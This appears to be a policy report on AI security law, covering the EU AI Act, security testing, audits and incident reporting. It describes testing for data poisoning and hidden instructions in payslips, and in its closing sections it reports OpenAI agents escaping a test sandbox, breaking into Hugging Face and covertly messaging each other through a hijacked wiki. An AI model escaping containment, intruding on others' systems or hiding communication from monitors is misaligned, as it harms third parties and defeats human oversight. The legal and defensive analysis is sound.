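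A 2026 amendment requires an original provider to tell a new one about "known limitations and failure modes". It applies when someone rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another AI system into a high-risk one. A model on its own is not an AI system, so the rule probably does not cover the developer here. It could apply if the manufacturer had started from a finished chat assistant, unless that assistant's provider had ruled out high-risk uses.

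The manufacturer's duty is clearer. If the manufacturer has reason to think that its system no longer complies, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform the hospital. It must also tell the authorities if the system presents a risk to health. ETSI would have the hospital pass the warning on to its radiologists.

If a radiologist discovers the flaw first and the hospital has reason to think that normal use may endanger patients, the hospital must suspend use of the system and tell the manufacturer or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If a patient has already suffered serious harm, the hospital must immediately tell the manufacturer first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

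The manufacturer is responsible for the patch, even though only the model developer can retrain a model that the manufacturer rents. The manufacturer can meanwhile add a filter that removes text from scans before they reach the model. Under EN 304 223, the manufacturer counts as a developer because it adapted the model, and developers must supply security patches "where possible" and have plans for when they cannot. The hospital then installs the patch as instructed.

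### When a patch becomes a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment, which for this device involves an outside body. The possible repairs differ in this respect:

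| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer adds a text filter, and tests show no other effect | Probably not |
| The manufacturer installs a retrained model within limits it set in the original assessment | No |
| The manufacturer installs a new model outside those limits, and accuracy changes significantly | Probably |
| The hospital replaces the model itself, and accuracy changes significantly | Probably, and the hospital becomes the provider |

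The wording is somewhat difficult to apply, because a patch that improves security also "affects" compliance. A sensible reading is that the effect must include a new or greater risk. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar definition, and according to Schnurr, the Commission's draft guidance on that Act distinguishes routine software updates in this way. Guidance under the AI Act should adopt the same test, because manufacturers would otherwise have a reason to delay repairs.

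A retrained model is harder to judge than a filter. Suppose retraining removes a security flaw and raises the share of tumours the model finds from 94% to 95%, but lowers it from 93% to 86% among patients under 40. If a new assessment is necessary, general EU product guidance allows the manufacturer to reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

The manufacturer can prepare by including possible model changes in the original assessment. It could plan to accept a retrained model only if it finds at least 92% of tumours in every age group. The model in the example would fail this test, but one that passed could reach hospitals sooner. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. A very broad plan would defeat its purpose, so the outside body should insist on measurable limits.

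If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may also change it without telling the manufacturer. The device would then no longer use the model that the outside body assessed. ETSI recommends versioned interfaces, which let customers keep using a particular version, and early access for testing. The manufacturer should make both a condition of the contract.

The hospital has a further problem if it connects several systems. In an example from Schnurr, one system estimates patients' surgical risk, and a ward alarm uses the estimate to set its sensitivity. An update improves the estimates for elderly patients, but the alarm now receives scores outside the range for which its maker validated it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, yet the alarm may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Schnurr considers it unclear who is responsible. The hospital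 is best placed to test the combination, because it may be the only party that knows the two systems are connected.

### Retiring the system

Hospitals often keep equipment longer than its software receives updates. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to state the system's expected lifetime but sets no minimum period for security updates. The Cyber Resilience Act normally requires at least five years of support but excludes medical devices. Hospitals should therefore agree an end date for updates before they buy.

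The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that officials added a principle on secure disposal at the end of a system's life to the British code after a public consultation. The principle later became part of EN 304 223. An operator that shuts a system down must involve the data custodians, but the standard's duty to delete data and configuration details does not mention weights. If the manufacturer fine-tuned a copy of the model on the hospital's scans, the weights may still contain information about patients after both companies have deleted the scans, so the contract should cover the weights and all backups.

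The hospital must keep its logs for the required period, and the manufacturer must keep its technical documentation for ten years after it puts the system on the market. Investigators may need both if someone later discovers that an attacker manipulated scans.

### How many organisations have such measures

Surveys suggest that basic procedures are spreading but far from universal. The World Economic Forum surveyed about 800 executives and security specialists in 92 countries for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*. It found that 64% of their organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. The respondents were not a random sample, and a "process" could range from a short questionnaire to months of testing.

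For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed staff at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these organisations, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one, and 13% had suffered a breach of AI models or applications. Of that 13%, 97% lacked proper AI access controls.

The last figure is based on only 78 organisations (13% of 600). The report doesn't show how many organisations without an AI breach lacked the same controls, so it cannot establish that the missing controls caused the breaches. IBM sells security products, and organisations that have suffered a breach may be worse prepared than others. Neither survey measures how many organisations have supplier contracts or disposal plans of the kind described here.

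### The complaint about paperwork

Device manufacturers object to proving similar things twice. In its statement *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, regrets that medical technology remains subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements while industrial AI gained an exemption. A small manufacturer might have to take an engineer off testing to prepare documents for both regimes.

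The Act partly addresses this objection. Manufacturers can add its requirements to the quality system they already run under medical device law, and the effort must be proportionate to their size. The Commission's power to limit duties that product laws already cover also extends to Articles 17 to 25, but not to the hospital's duties under Article 26.

Many organisations want more detailed rules. Respondents to the consultation that led to the UK's implementation guide also asked for sub-provisions in the code itself, but the government left them out, partly to avoid making the code prescriptive.

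Records also help in an emergency. If a manufacturer has sold the system to 300 hospitals and recorded which model version each one uses, it can warn the affected hospitals the same day. Without these records, it has to contact all 300 and wait for their answers.

The critics are right that organisations can write policies without acting on them. In IBM's survey, only 34% of the organisations with AI governance policies regularly checked for staff use of unapproved AI tools. Rules can reduce this problem by requiring organisations to practise their written plans. EN 304 223, for example, requires developers and operators to test their incident and recovery plans. If the hospital has practised working for a day without the diagnostic system, it can switch the system off as soon as the warning arrives.

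## Testing and proving that the measures work

Providers can check their technical measures by attacking their own system before anyone else does. Suppose a software company wants to sell the loan agent described earlier, which reads payslips and recommends decisions, to banks in the EU. The company has screened the training data, filtered the inputs and narrowed the agent's permissions. It now has to find out how well these measures work and then convince others that they do.

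### Kinds of test

The draft standard prEN 18282 covers testing in less than four pages. CEN-CENELEC lists tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and exploitation of the model, along with "composite and red-team testing", which combines several methods.

In a poisoning-resistance test, the company copies its fine-tuning data and plants, say, 250 false loan files in the copy. Each file names the same invented employer and is labelled "approve". The company runs its usual screening, trains a test model on the remaining data and counts how many planted files got through. It also compares how often the employer's name gets a bad application approved by the test model and by a model trained on the original data. This tests how the company handles data, but it can't show that the finished product has no backdoor, because the company doesn't know what trigger a real attacker would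 have chosen.

Adversarial tests use manipulated inputs, such as payslips with hidden instructions. Testers have to decide beforehand what counts as a success. An agent that repeats the instruction in its notes but takes no action has arguably resisted the attack.

To test confidentiality, the company can give testers 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 similar ones from elsewhere, and ask them to tell the two groups apart using only the model's answers. Guessing gives a score of about 50%, but an average close to that can hide a serious leak. If the testers identify ten people with certainty and guess the other 1,990, they will get about 1,005 right, or 50.25%. That score looks harmless, although the leak is serious for those ten people. The test report should therefore state how many people the testers could identify with near certainty.

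A penetration test is an attempt to break into the servers, accounts and networks around the model. prEN 18282 does not cover these tests, so a bank should ask for the results separately.

A red team receives a goal, such as obtaining another customer's file, and chooses its own method. It might trick a loan officer into revealing a password, upload a manipulated payslip from that account and then use a reporting program that the agent can start. Each weakness might look minor if tested separately. The result depends heavily on the team's skill and time, so a finding of no weaknesses means little unless the company also states who tried and for how long.

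### How much the attacker knows

The same system can pass or fail depending on what its testers know about it. ETSI's technical report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* lists separate techniques for testers with "zero knowledge" of the model's inner workings. One of these, the boundary attack, uses only the model's final decision. The tester starts with an image that the model already gets wrong and changes it step by step to resemble a genuine one, keeping each change only if the model still gets the image wrong. This produces an image that looks genuine to a person but that the model misclassifies.

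Testers who have the weights can work much faster, because they can calculate which change to each pixel will increase the model's error most. The Carlini/Wagner attack, also in the ETSI report, uses this method. A provider that builds on an open-weight model should plan for attackers with the same access, since anyone can download the weights and practise on them. For a closed model, a test with zero knowledge of the model is more realistic, but it underestimates the risk if the weights leak or a former employee describes the filters.

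ETSI's report also has a chapter on test adequacy, or when testers have done enough. Testers of ordinary software often measure coverage, the share of a program's instructions that their tests have run. The equivalent for a neural network is the share of its artificial neurons that the test inputs have activated. This measure is doubtful, because a 2020 study by Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that test sets built for higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects.

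### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the testers send the loan agent 300 manipulated payslips and none succeeds. The true success rate p could still be above zero. The highest rate that fits this result reasonably well is the one at which 300 failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

If all 300 attempts in a test fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1% per attempt. A bank that receives ten manipulated payslips a day, or 3,650 a year, might still see about 36 of them succeed. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. A single success in the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

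The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers used ten tricks and sent each one in 30 nearly identical versions, they effectively have only ten results. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 26%.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. Adaptive attackers often succeed where fixed attacks fail, so testing with 300 old attacks provides little evidence of how the agent would withstand a fraudster who studies its replies. Anyone reporting a success rate should therefore always describe the attacks, the number of attempts and what the testers knew.

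### Setting a pass mark

An acceptance criterion defines in advance which test result is good enough, and the AI Act lets the provider set the figure. For the loan agent, a usable criterion might be that, in 300 independent attempts by testers who know how the defences work, none exposes another customer's file and at most two get a false income accepted. The limit is stricter for leaks because the bank can check an income with the employer but cannot recall a leaked file.

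The provider also has to count every test run. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, a test of 300 attempts will record no successes about 5% of the time by luck. A provider that repeats the test 20 times with fresh attacks, without meaningfully changing the system, has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean result to show its customers. This can happen without bad intentions, because engineers tend to look for faults in a test they have failed and accept one they have passed. The rules should therefore require providers to document failed runs as well.

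### When to test again

A test result describes one version of a system. The system can change when its model is retrained, when it gets new training data or a different system prompt, or when a tool is added. A system that keeps learning after release can also become different from the tested version without any decision by its provider.

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, requires the developer to test an AI system before release and the operator to test it again before deployment, according to *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, a blog post by HackerOne, which sells security testing. The second test makes sense because an operator such as a bank may connect the system to databases and mailboxes that the developer has never seen. The standard recommends new tests after a major update but does not require them.

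prEN 18282 has a clause on "life cycle triggers" for repeating tests. The AI Act itself requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification of the system. If researchers publish a much stronger attack, the old result may be worthless although the system is the same. The provider's duty to monitor its system after sale should catch this, but a criterion that names new attacks as a reason to retest would be clearer.

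### Conformity assessment in the EU

The software company can assess the loan agent itself. According to the text of the Act published by Osborne Clarke, this procedure, called "internal control", applies to loans, recruitment, education, law enforcement and every other area in Annex III except biometrics. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database, without having to show the test results to an outsider first.

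Providers of biometric systems, such as software that searches a crowd for particular faces, can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, must do the assessment. If a police force, an immigration authority or an asylum authority will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does it instead. Until the Commission cites a cybersecurity standard or issues a specification, providers of biometric systems cannot avoid an outside assessment.

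Regulated products are assessed under their own product laws. A notified body for medical devices will also check whether the hospital's tumour-detection system meets the AI requirements. If the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy the body, it can ask for more or carry out its own. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable methods have failed.

A notified body's certificate lasts up to five years for regulated products and up to four for Annex III systems. These are long periods when attacks change every few months, though the body can suspend or withdraw a certificate earlier.

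The public can see only part of the results. For most systems in Annex III, the EU database will contain the declaration and the instructions for use, which state the tested level of cybersecurity. The test reports stay with the provider and any notified body. Entries for law enforcement and migration systems are not public.

There may also be too few notified bodies. In its proposal for the 2026 amendments, the European Commission reported delays in designating them. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can temporarily assess high-risk AI in those products, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. Designation will depend on the underlying technology as well as the product, so experience with scanners will not automatically qualify a body to assess language models.

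### Illinois's annual audits

A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that requires it to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights, so the audit covers it too.

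Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. If the framework contains a firm promise, such as two-person approval for copying weights, the auditor can compare it with the access logs. If the framework is vague, the auditor has much less to check. The audit therefore does not make up for the law's lack of a minimum level of security.

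The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so they might not learn exactly how the developer protects its weights.

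A developer can satisfy the Illinois law by following a federal regime that the state has recognised as equivalent. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that such a regime must include independent audits, a condition that California and New York do not impose.

### Assessment and filing in China

In China, providers of public generative AI services that can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They can do the assessment themselves or hire an outside organisation. They submit the report to the regulator's provincial office, and officials can test the service themselves before accepting the filing.

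China's system sets numerical pass marks, unlike the European one. Under the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, assessors test the model with at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of its outputs must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. But like the standard's limits on training data, these figures mainly concern unlawful content, so a service could score perfectly and still follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a document.

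The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the filing (302 by the end of 2024), but not their assessment reports. An application that merely calls a filed model through its interface needs only a simpler local registration. If the loan agent needed to file at all, its developer could take that route, even though most of the agent's dangerous features are in the tools and permissions added around the model.

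### Certification in South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's scheme is voluntary. Article 30 of the AI Basic Act allows the science ministry to support private bodies that verify and certify the safety and reliability of AI. Businesses must "endeavour" to obtain verification and certification before they offer high-impact AI, and public bodies that want to use such AI must give preference to certified products. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, ran a certification for trustworthy AI before the Act took effect, using its own list of requirements.

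Korea requires large online services to hold a separate certificate. The Korea Internet & Security Agency or an approved body examines their security management system and checks it again each year during the certificate's three-year term. These checks give some assurance about passwords, servers and staff procedures, but much less about manipulated inputs.

Vietnam's rules, as written, are stricter. High-risk systems there must undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and after significant changes, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley.

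### The American companies' promise to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise carries out an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

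The companies are due to hire the auditors before they have settled the standards for the controls. This order is defensible because an auditor can help to prepare an audit, but the contracts may have to change once the standards exist. The auditors also may not examine the protection of weights in any depth. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". Hiring an outside auditor goes further than that, but a company can still dismiss an auditor whose findings it dislikes, and no statute requires it to publish the findings.

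Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. The accord probably could not replace the Illinois audit in its present form, because Illinois recognises only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents that also cover the reporting of critical safety incidents.

| Scheme | Subject | Examiner | Pass mark | What the public sees |
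|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most stand-alone high-risk systems | Quality system, technical documentation and tests | The provider | The Act's requirements, with the provider's own thresholds | Declaration and instructions for use, with exceptions |
| EU, many biometric systems and regulated products | The same, with further tests if needed | A notified body or public authority | The Act's requirements | At most the certificate, declaration and instructions |
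| Illinois, from 2028 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | An auditor the developer hires | "Substantially complied" | A summary and a redacted report |
| China | Training data, outputs and service security | The provider or an outside organisation, then the regulator | Numerical limits, mainly on content | The name of the service |
| South Korea, AI certification | Safety and reliability | A private certifier | The certifier's requirements | The certificate, if the holder shows it |
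| White House accord | Internal controls and model safety | An auditor each company hires | Standards due in January 2027 | Nothing that a law requires |

### Whether outside auditors make a difference

A provider that tests its own system loses sales if the system fails, and it also chooses the attacks, the pass threshold and when to stop testing. The law firm Cooley sees outside verification as a way to show that written procedures work and to find weaknesses before they lead to enforcement or a lawsuit. Cooley advises companies on audits, so it benefits from new audit duties, but its point is sound.

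Hiring an outsider does not remove the bias if the company picks and pays the outsider. The best evidence comes from pollution audits of industrial plants, which Esther Duflo and colleagues studied in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

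This evidence suggests that the Illinois rules address only part of the problem. An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still want the developer's business next year. European providers can normally choose their notified body too. The exception is certain high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body, although the provider still pays it directly. Legislators could extend this method to other systems at little cost.

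An AI audit limited to documents would be weak evidence that a measure works, because a company can describe a filter that it has switched off. Europe's checks on medical devices had a similar weakness. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, unless there were signs of a problem. The medical device law adopted that year made unannounced visits compulsory.

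Few people are qualified to audit AI safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. This is a reason to start outside audits with a few powerful models, as Illinois does, rather than with every recruitment program. EU law allows a similar approach. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more areas of Annex III, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

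The missing pass mark is harder to fix. Duflo's team could recheck a chimney's emissions against a legal limit. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those cover how to collect evidence, not how many attacks a model may fail to resist. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same developer and disagree. Without a pass mark, an auditor can still check whether the company ran the tests it describes, how many runs it left out and whether its alarms work.

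An auditor who knows how a developer protects its model weights is another target for thieves, and an unredacted audit report would help them. Illinois therefore lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the premises. Strict limits can also stop auditors from proving what they found, so the developer and the auditor should agree on the limits before work begins. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, which gives developers a reason to keep the wording vague.

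Auditors can run many checks without access to the weights. For example, an auditor can ask an engineer to copy a worthless file the same size as the weights from the protected server to an unapproved device, without warning the security team, and then see whether the system blocks the transfer and how long it takes for anyone to contact the engineer.

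## Incident reporting, penalties and enforcement

When an alarm goes off, someone on the security team has to establish what happened and decide whether the law requires a report. That depends on where the company does business and, in three American states, on whether anyone has died or been injured.

### From a log entry to a reportable event

A log is a record that software writes as it runs, usually one line per event. When somebody copies a model's weights, a good log shows which account read the file, when, how much it read and where it sent the data. Monitoring software checks each line against a set of rules and raises an alert when an event breaks one. A rule might say, for example, that only the servers answering customers may read the weights. An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled backup. If there is none, the company has a security incident, and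 its lawyers check whether each applicable law requires the company to report it.

If a log shows who read a model's weights but not where the data went, the company may be unable to tell later whether the weights were stolen or someone only tried to steal them. An intruder with administrator rights may also delete the entries that show the break-in, so companies should send logs to a separate machine that accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones.

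The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and deployers can spot risks and monitor how the system operates. These logs may record a manipulated payslip but not the theft of model weights from a storage server, where the system isn't running. ETSI's baseline standard recommends but does not require searching logs for attacks, so an operator could conform to it and still not notice an attack that its own logs had recorded.

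The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. In IBM's 2025 survey, organisations took an average of 241 days, or about eight months, to find and contain a data breach. A company that keeps its logs for only six months may already have deleted the entries showing how the intruder got in.

### Weights stolen on a Monday

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an analyst at a large Californian developer discovers that an outside attacker has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. The company sells the model in the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It also supplies an assistant, which customers install on their computers and which relies on the company's servers. Nobody has been harmed so far.

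The Cyber Resilience Act sets the earliest deadline. Its reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, well before the rest of the Act. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An incident is severe if it can damage the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. The theft of the weights probably qualifies because the installed assistant depends on them. If customers could use the model only through a website, the Act would probably not apply.

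Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of a copy of a model's weights may not yet have led to any of these.

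For companies that signed the Code of Practice, the Commission's reporting template allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and expressly includes the exfiltration (copying out) of weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission also makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the later steps as updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also watch media reports and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report incidents.

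California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. But AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) both define a reportable theft of model weights as one that "results in death or bodily injury". Illinois uses the same trigger, according to *Big tech, meet big oversight*, an overview by the law firm McDonald Hopkins. A company whose weights are stolen therefore does not have to report the theft under any of the three laws unless it has caused death or injury.

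| Rule | Does the theft alone trigger it? | First deadline if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably, because of the installed assistant | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Unclear | "without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Saturday 6 March |
| California, SB 53 | No, unless it causes death or injury | Tuesday 16 March |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, unless it causes death or injury | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
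| Illinois, SB 315 | No, unless it causes death or injury | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |

If an attacker opens files containing customers' names, the company must normally notify a European data protection authority within 72 hours. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that this period starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, not when it finishes investigating. The company can send missing details later.

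The starting point matters for the other deadlines too. New York's 72-hour deadline can start running when a developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that a reportable incident has occurred. If a Saturday alert contained those facts and the night shift ignored it, the company could not safely count the 72 hours from Monday.

China sets a much shorter deadline. Since November 2025, network operators there have had four hours to report a "relatively major" cybersecurity incident, a category that includes incidents causing direct losses above 5 million yuan (about €600,000). The theft of a frontier model's weights would probably exceed that threshold, though it would be hard to agree on the value of the loss.

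### Waiting for an injury

Suppose the thieves use the stolen model in a cyberattack on a hospital on Wednesday 10 March, and a patient dies. The company learns of the connection two days later. The theft is now a "critical safety incident" in all three states. The company must report it to New York and Illinois by Monday 15 March and to California by 27 March. New York therefore learns of the theft two weeks after the company did, too late to warn the hospital.

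All three states also have a 24-hour rule for imminent risks of death or serious injury, but it applies only to a "critical safety incident". If the developer had discovered the thieves' plan on Tuesday 9 March, the theft would not yet have injured anyone, so on a literal reading the rule would not have applied. Most companies would call the police anyway, but a legislature would normally want to guarantee that kind of warning.

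The requirement of harm was deliberate. A bill analysis by the California Legislature lists, among the amendments, narrowing certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". New York's earlier text was broader than its present one. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that the earlier text gave unauthorised access to weights as an example of a safety incident, without requiring an injury.

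California's act also contains a wider definition that includes thefts causing damage to or loss of property. But this definition is in the act's whistleblower provisions, where it helps determine which employees are protected, so it does not require companies to report such thefts.

Requiring an injury before a theft of model weights must be reported saves developers very little work and delays the information until it is least useful. There is a case for a narrow trigger, because companies face constant break-in attempts and a small state office could not usefully read a report on each. But completed thefts of frontier weights should be rare, and a report requires only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

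### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, regulators had to deal with an incident in which an AI system carried out the break-in. OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. HSF Kramer reports that the company had switched off some safety filters to measure the models' full ability and had confined the models to a sandbox with almost no outside connection.

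The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI believes they were looking for solutions to the test. The agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion and reported it to the police, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had not known about the breach until Hugging Face's announcement.

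Hugging Face logged over 17,000 events from the intrusion, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, but could not determine which model was behind them. Logs record what an attacker did on the victim's machines, but the evidence of where the agents came from was at OpenAI. The logs were still useful in Hugging Face's response, which Thompson Coburn (2026), an American law firm, attributes to the company's working knowledge of its systems, people who could interpret the records, and authority to isolate and rebuild the affected parts.

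In one later case, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that none of the monitoring in place had caught this. The five-day reporting period starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the duty to report is of little use for incidents the company never learns about.

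### Whether the law required a report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The dispute is mainly about Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty because of this exemption. Herbosch (2026) takes the opposite view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. MLex (2026), a legal news service, notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test.

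On a literal reading, the escape was not a real-world test. The Act defines such a test as one that takes a system outside the laboratory to gather data on its intended purpose, and OpenAI had planned to keep the system inside. Two other arguments favour a duty to report. Article 2(8) requires exempt research to comply with other EU law, and a company whose test breaks into someone else's servers may not have done so. The Commission also has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over the unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, Article 55 applied to it, and testing it again should not have suspended the duty to report.

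Even then, the breach had to count as serious. Stealing a few datasets and credentials hardly amounts to serious harm to property, although stealing personal data could have breached fundamental rights. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incident better. OpenAI had signed the Code, so it had good reason to report the breach regardless of what a court might decide about the Act.

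Later incidents suggest that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. In May its agents had used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on that case (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Accounts of the wiki incident conflict. According to The Next Web, the Commission confirmed a report about it, but Euractiv's later article of 18 September states that OpenAI did not report it.

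American law probably did not require a report on Hugging Face either. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws. Three require actual harm, such as a bodily injury, which rules them out. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, and it has several conditions:

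| Condition | Does the Hugging Face breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Unclear: the agents may simply have used every available means, without hiding it |
| No evaluation was designed to produce this behaviour | Arguably: the test was meant to measure attacks inside a closed environment |
| The incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Doubtful: the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured |

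Arnold and Llerena object that a report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer often cannot know whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields or reveal a security failure, whether or not anyone was harmed. Most of these reports could be brief and periodic, with immediate notice only for the worst cases.

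### Duties that look outward

There is a wider gap than the disputed exemption, because many of the security duties assume that somebody is attacking the AI system. Article 15(5) concerns "unauthorised third parties", and the American clause on weights concerns people who might alter or transfer them. In the OpenAI test, nobody attacked the models, stole their weights or planted an instruction. A provider could therefore fully comply with both rules and still release an agent into someone else's network.

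An organisation that AI agents enter without authorisation still has its usual reporting duties. According to HSF Kramer, a personal data breach under the GDPR can be accidental and does not require a human attacker. If the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems had taken Europeans' personal data, Hugging Face would have had to notify an authority within 72 hours and defend its own security measures. An organisation covered by the NIS 2 Directive would also have owed an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. The company that ran the agents has no comparable duty to warn the organisations they enter, although it may be the only one that can identify those organisations.

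Criminal law has a similar difficulty because Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. The law firm HSF Kramer considers it untested how this applies to someone who started an AI agent without expecting it to break in anywhere. A civil negligence claim looks easier, because a court can ask whether the company designed its test with reasonable care.

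Some rules address risks from the model itself, notably the Code of Practice's sandboxing requirement and the American frameworks' item on models that circumvent oversight. Both help, but the first is voluntary, and the second lets each company choose its own measures.

### Existing practice or new rules

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, argues that the incident was mainly a failure of ordinary security. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) cites the published investigations as evidence that stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited it. It calls for legislation to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security. EFF believes legislators should respond to risks that the incidents have demonstrated rather than to doomsday scenarios.

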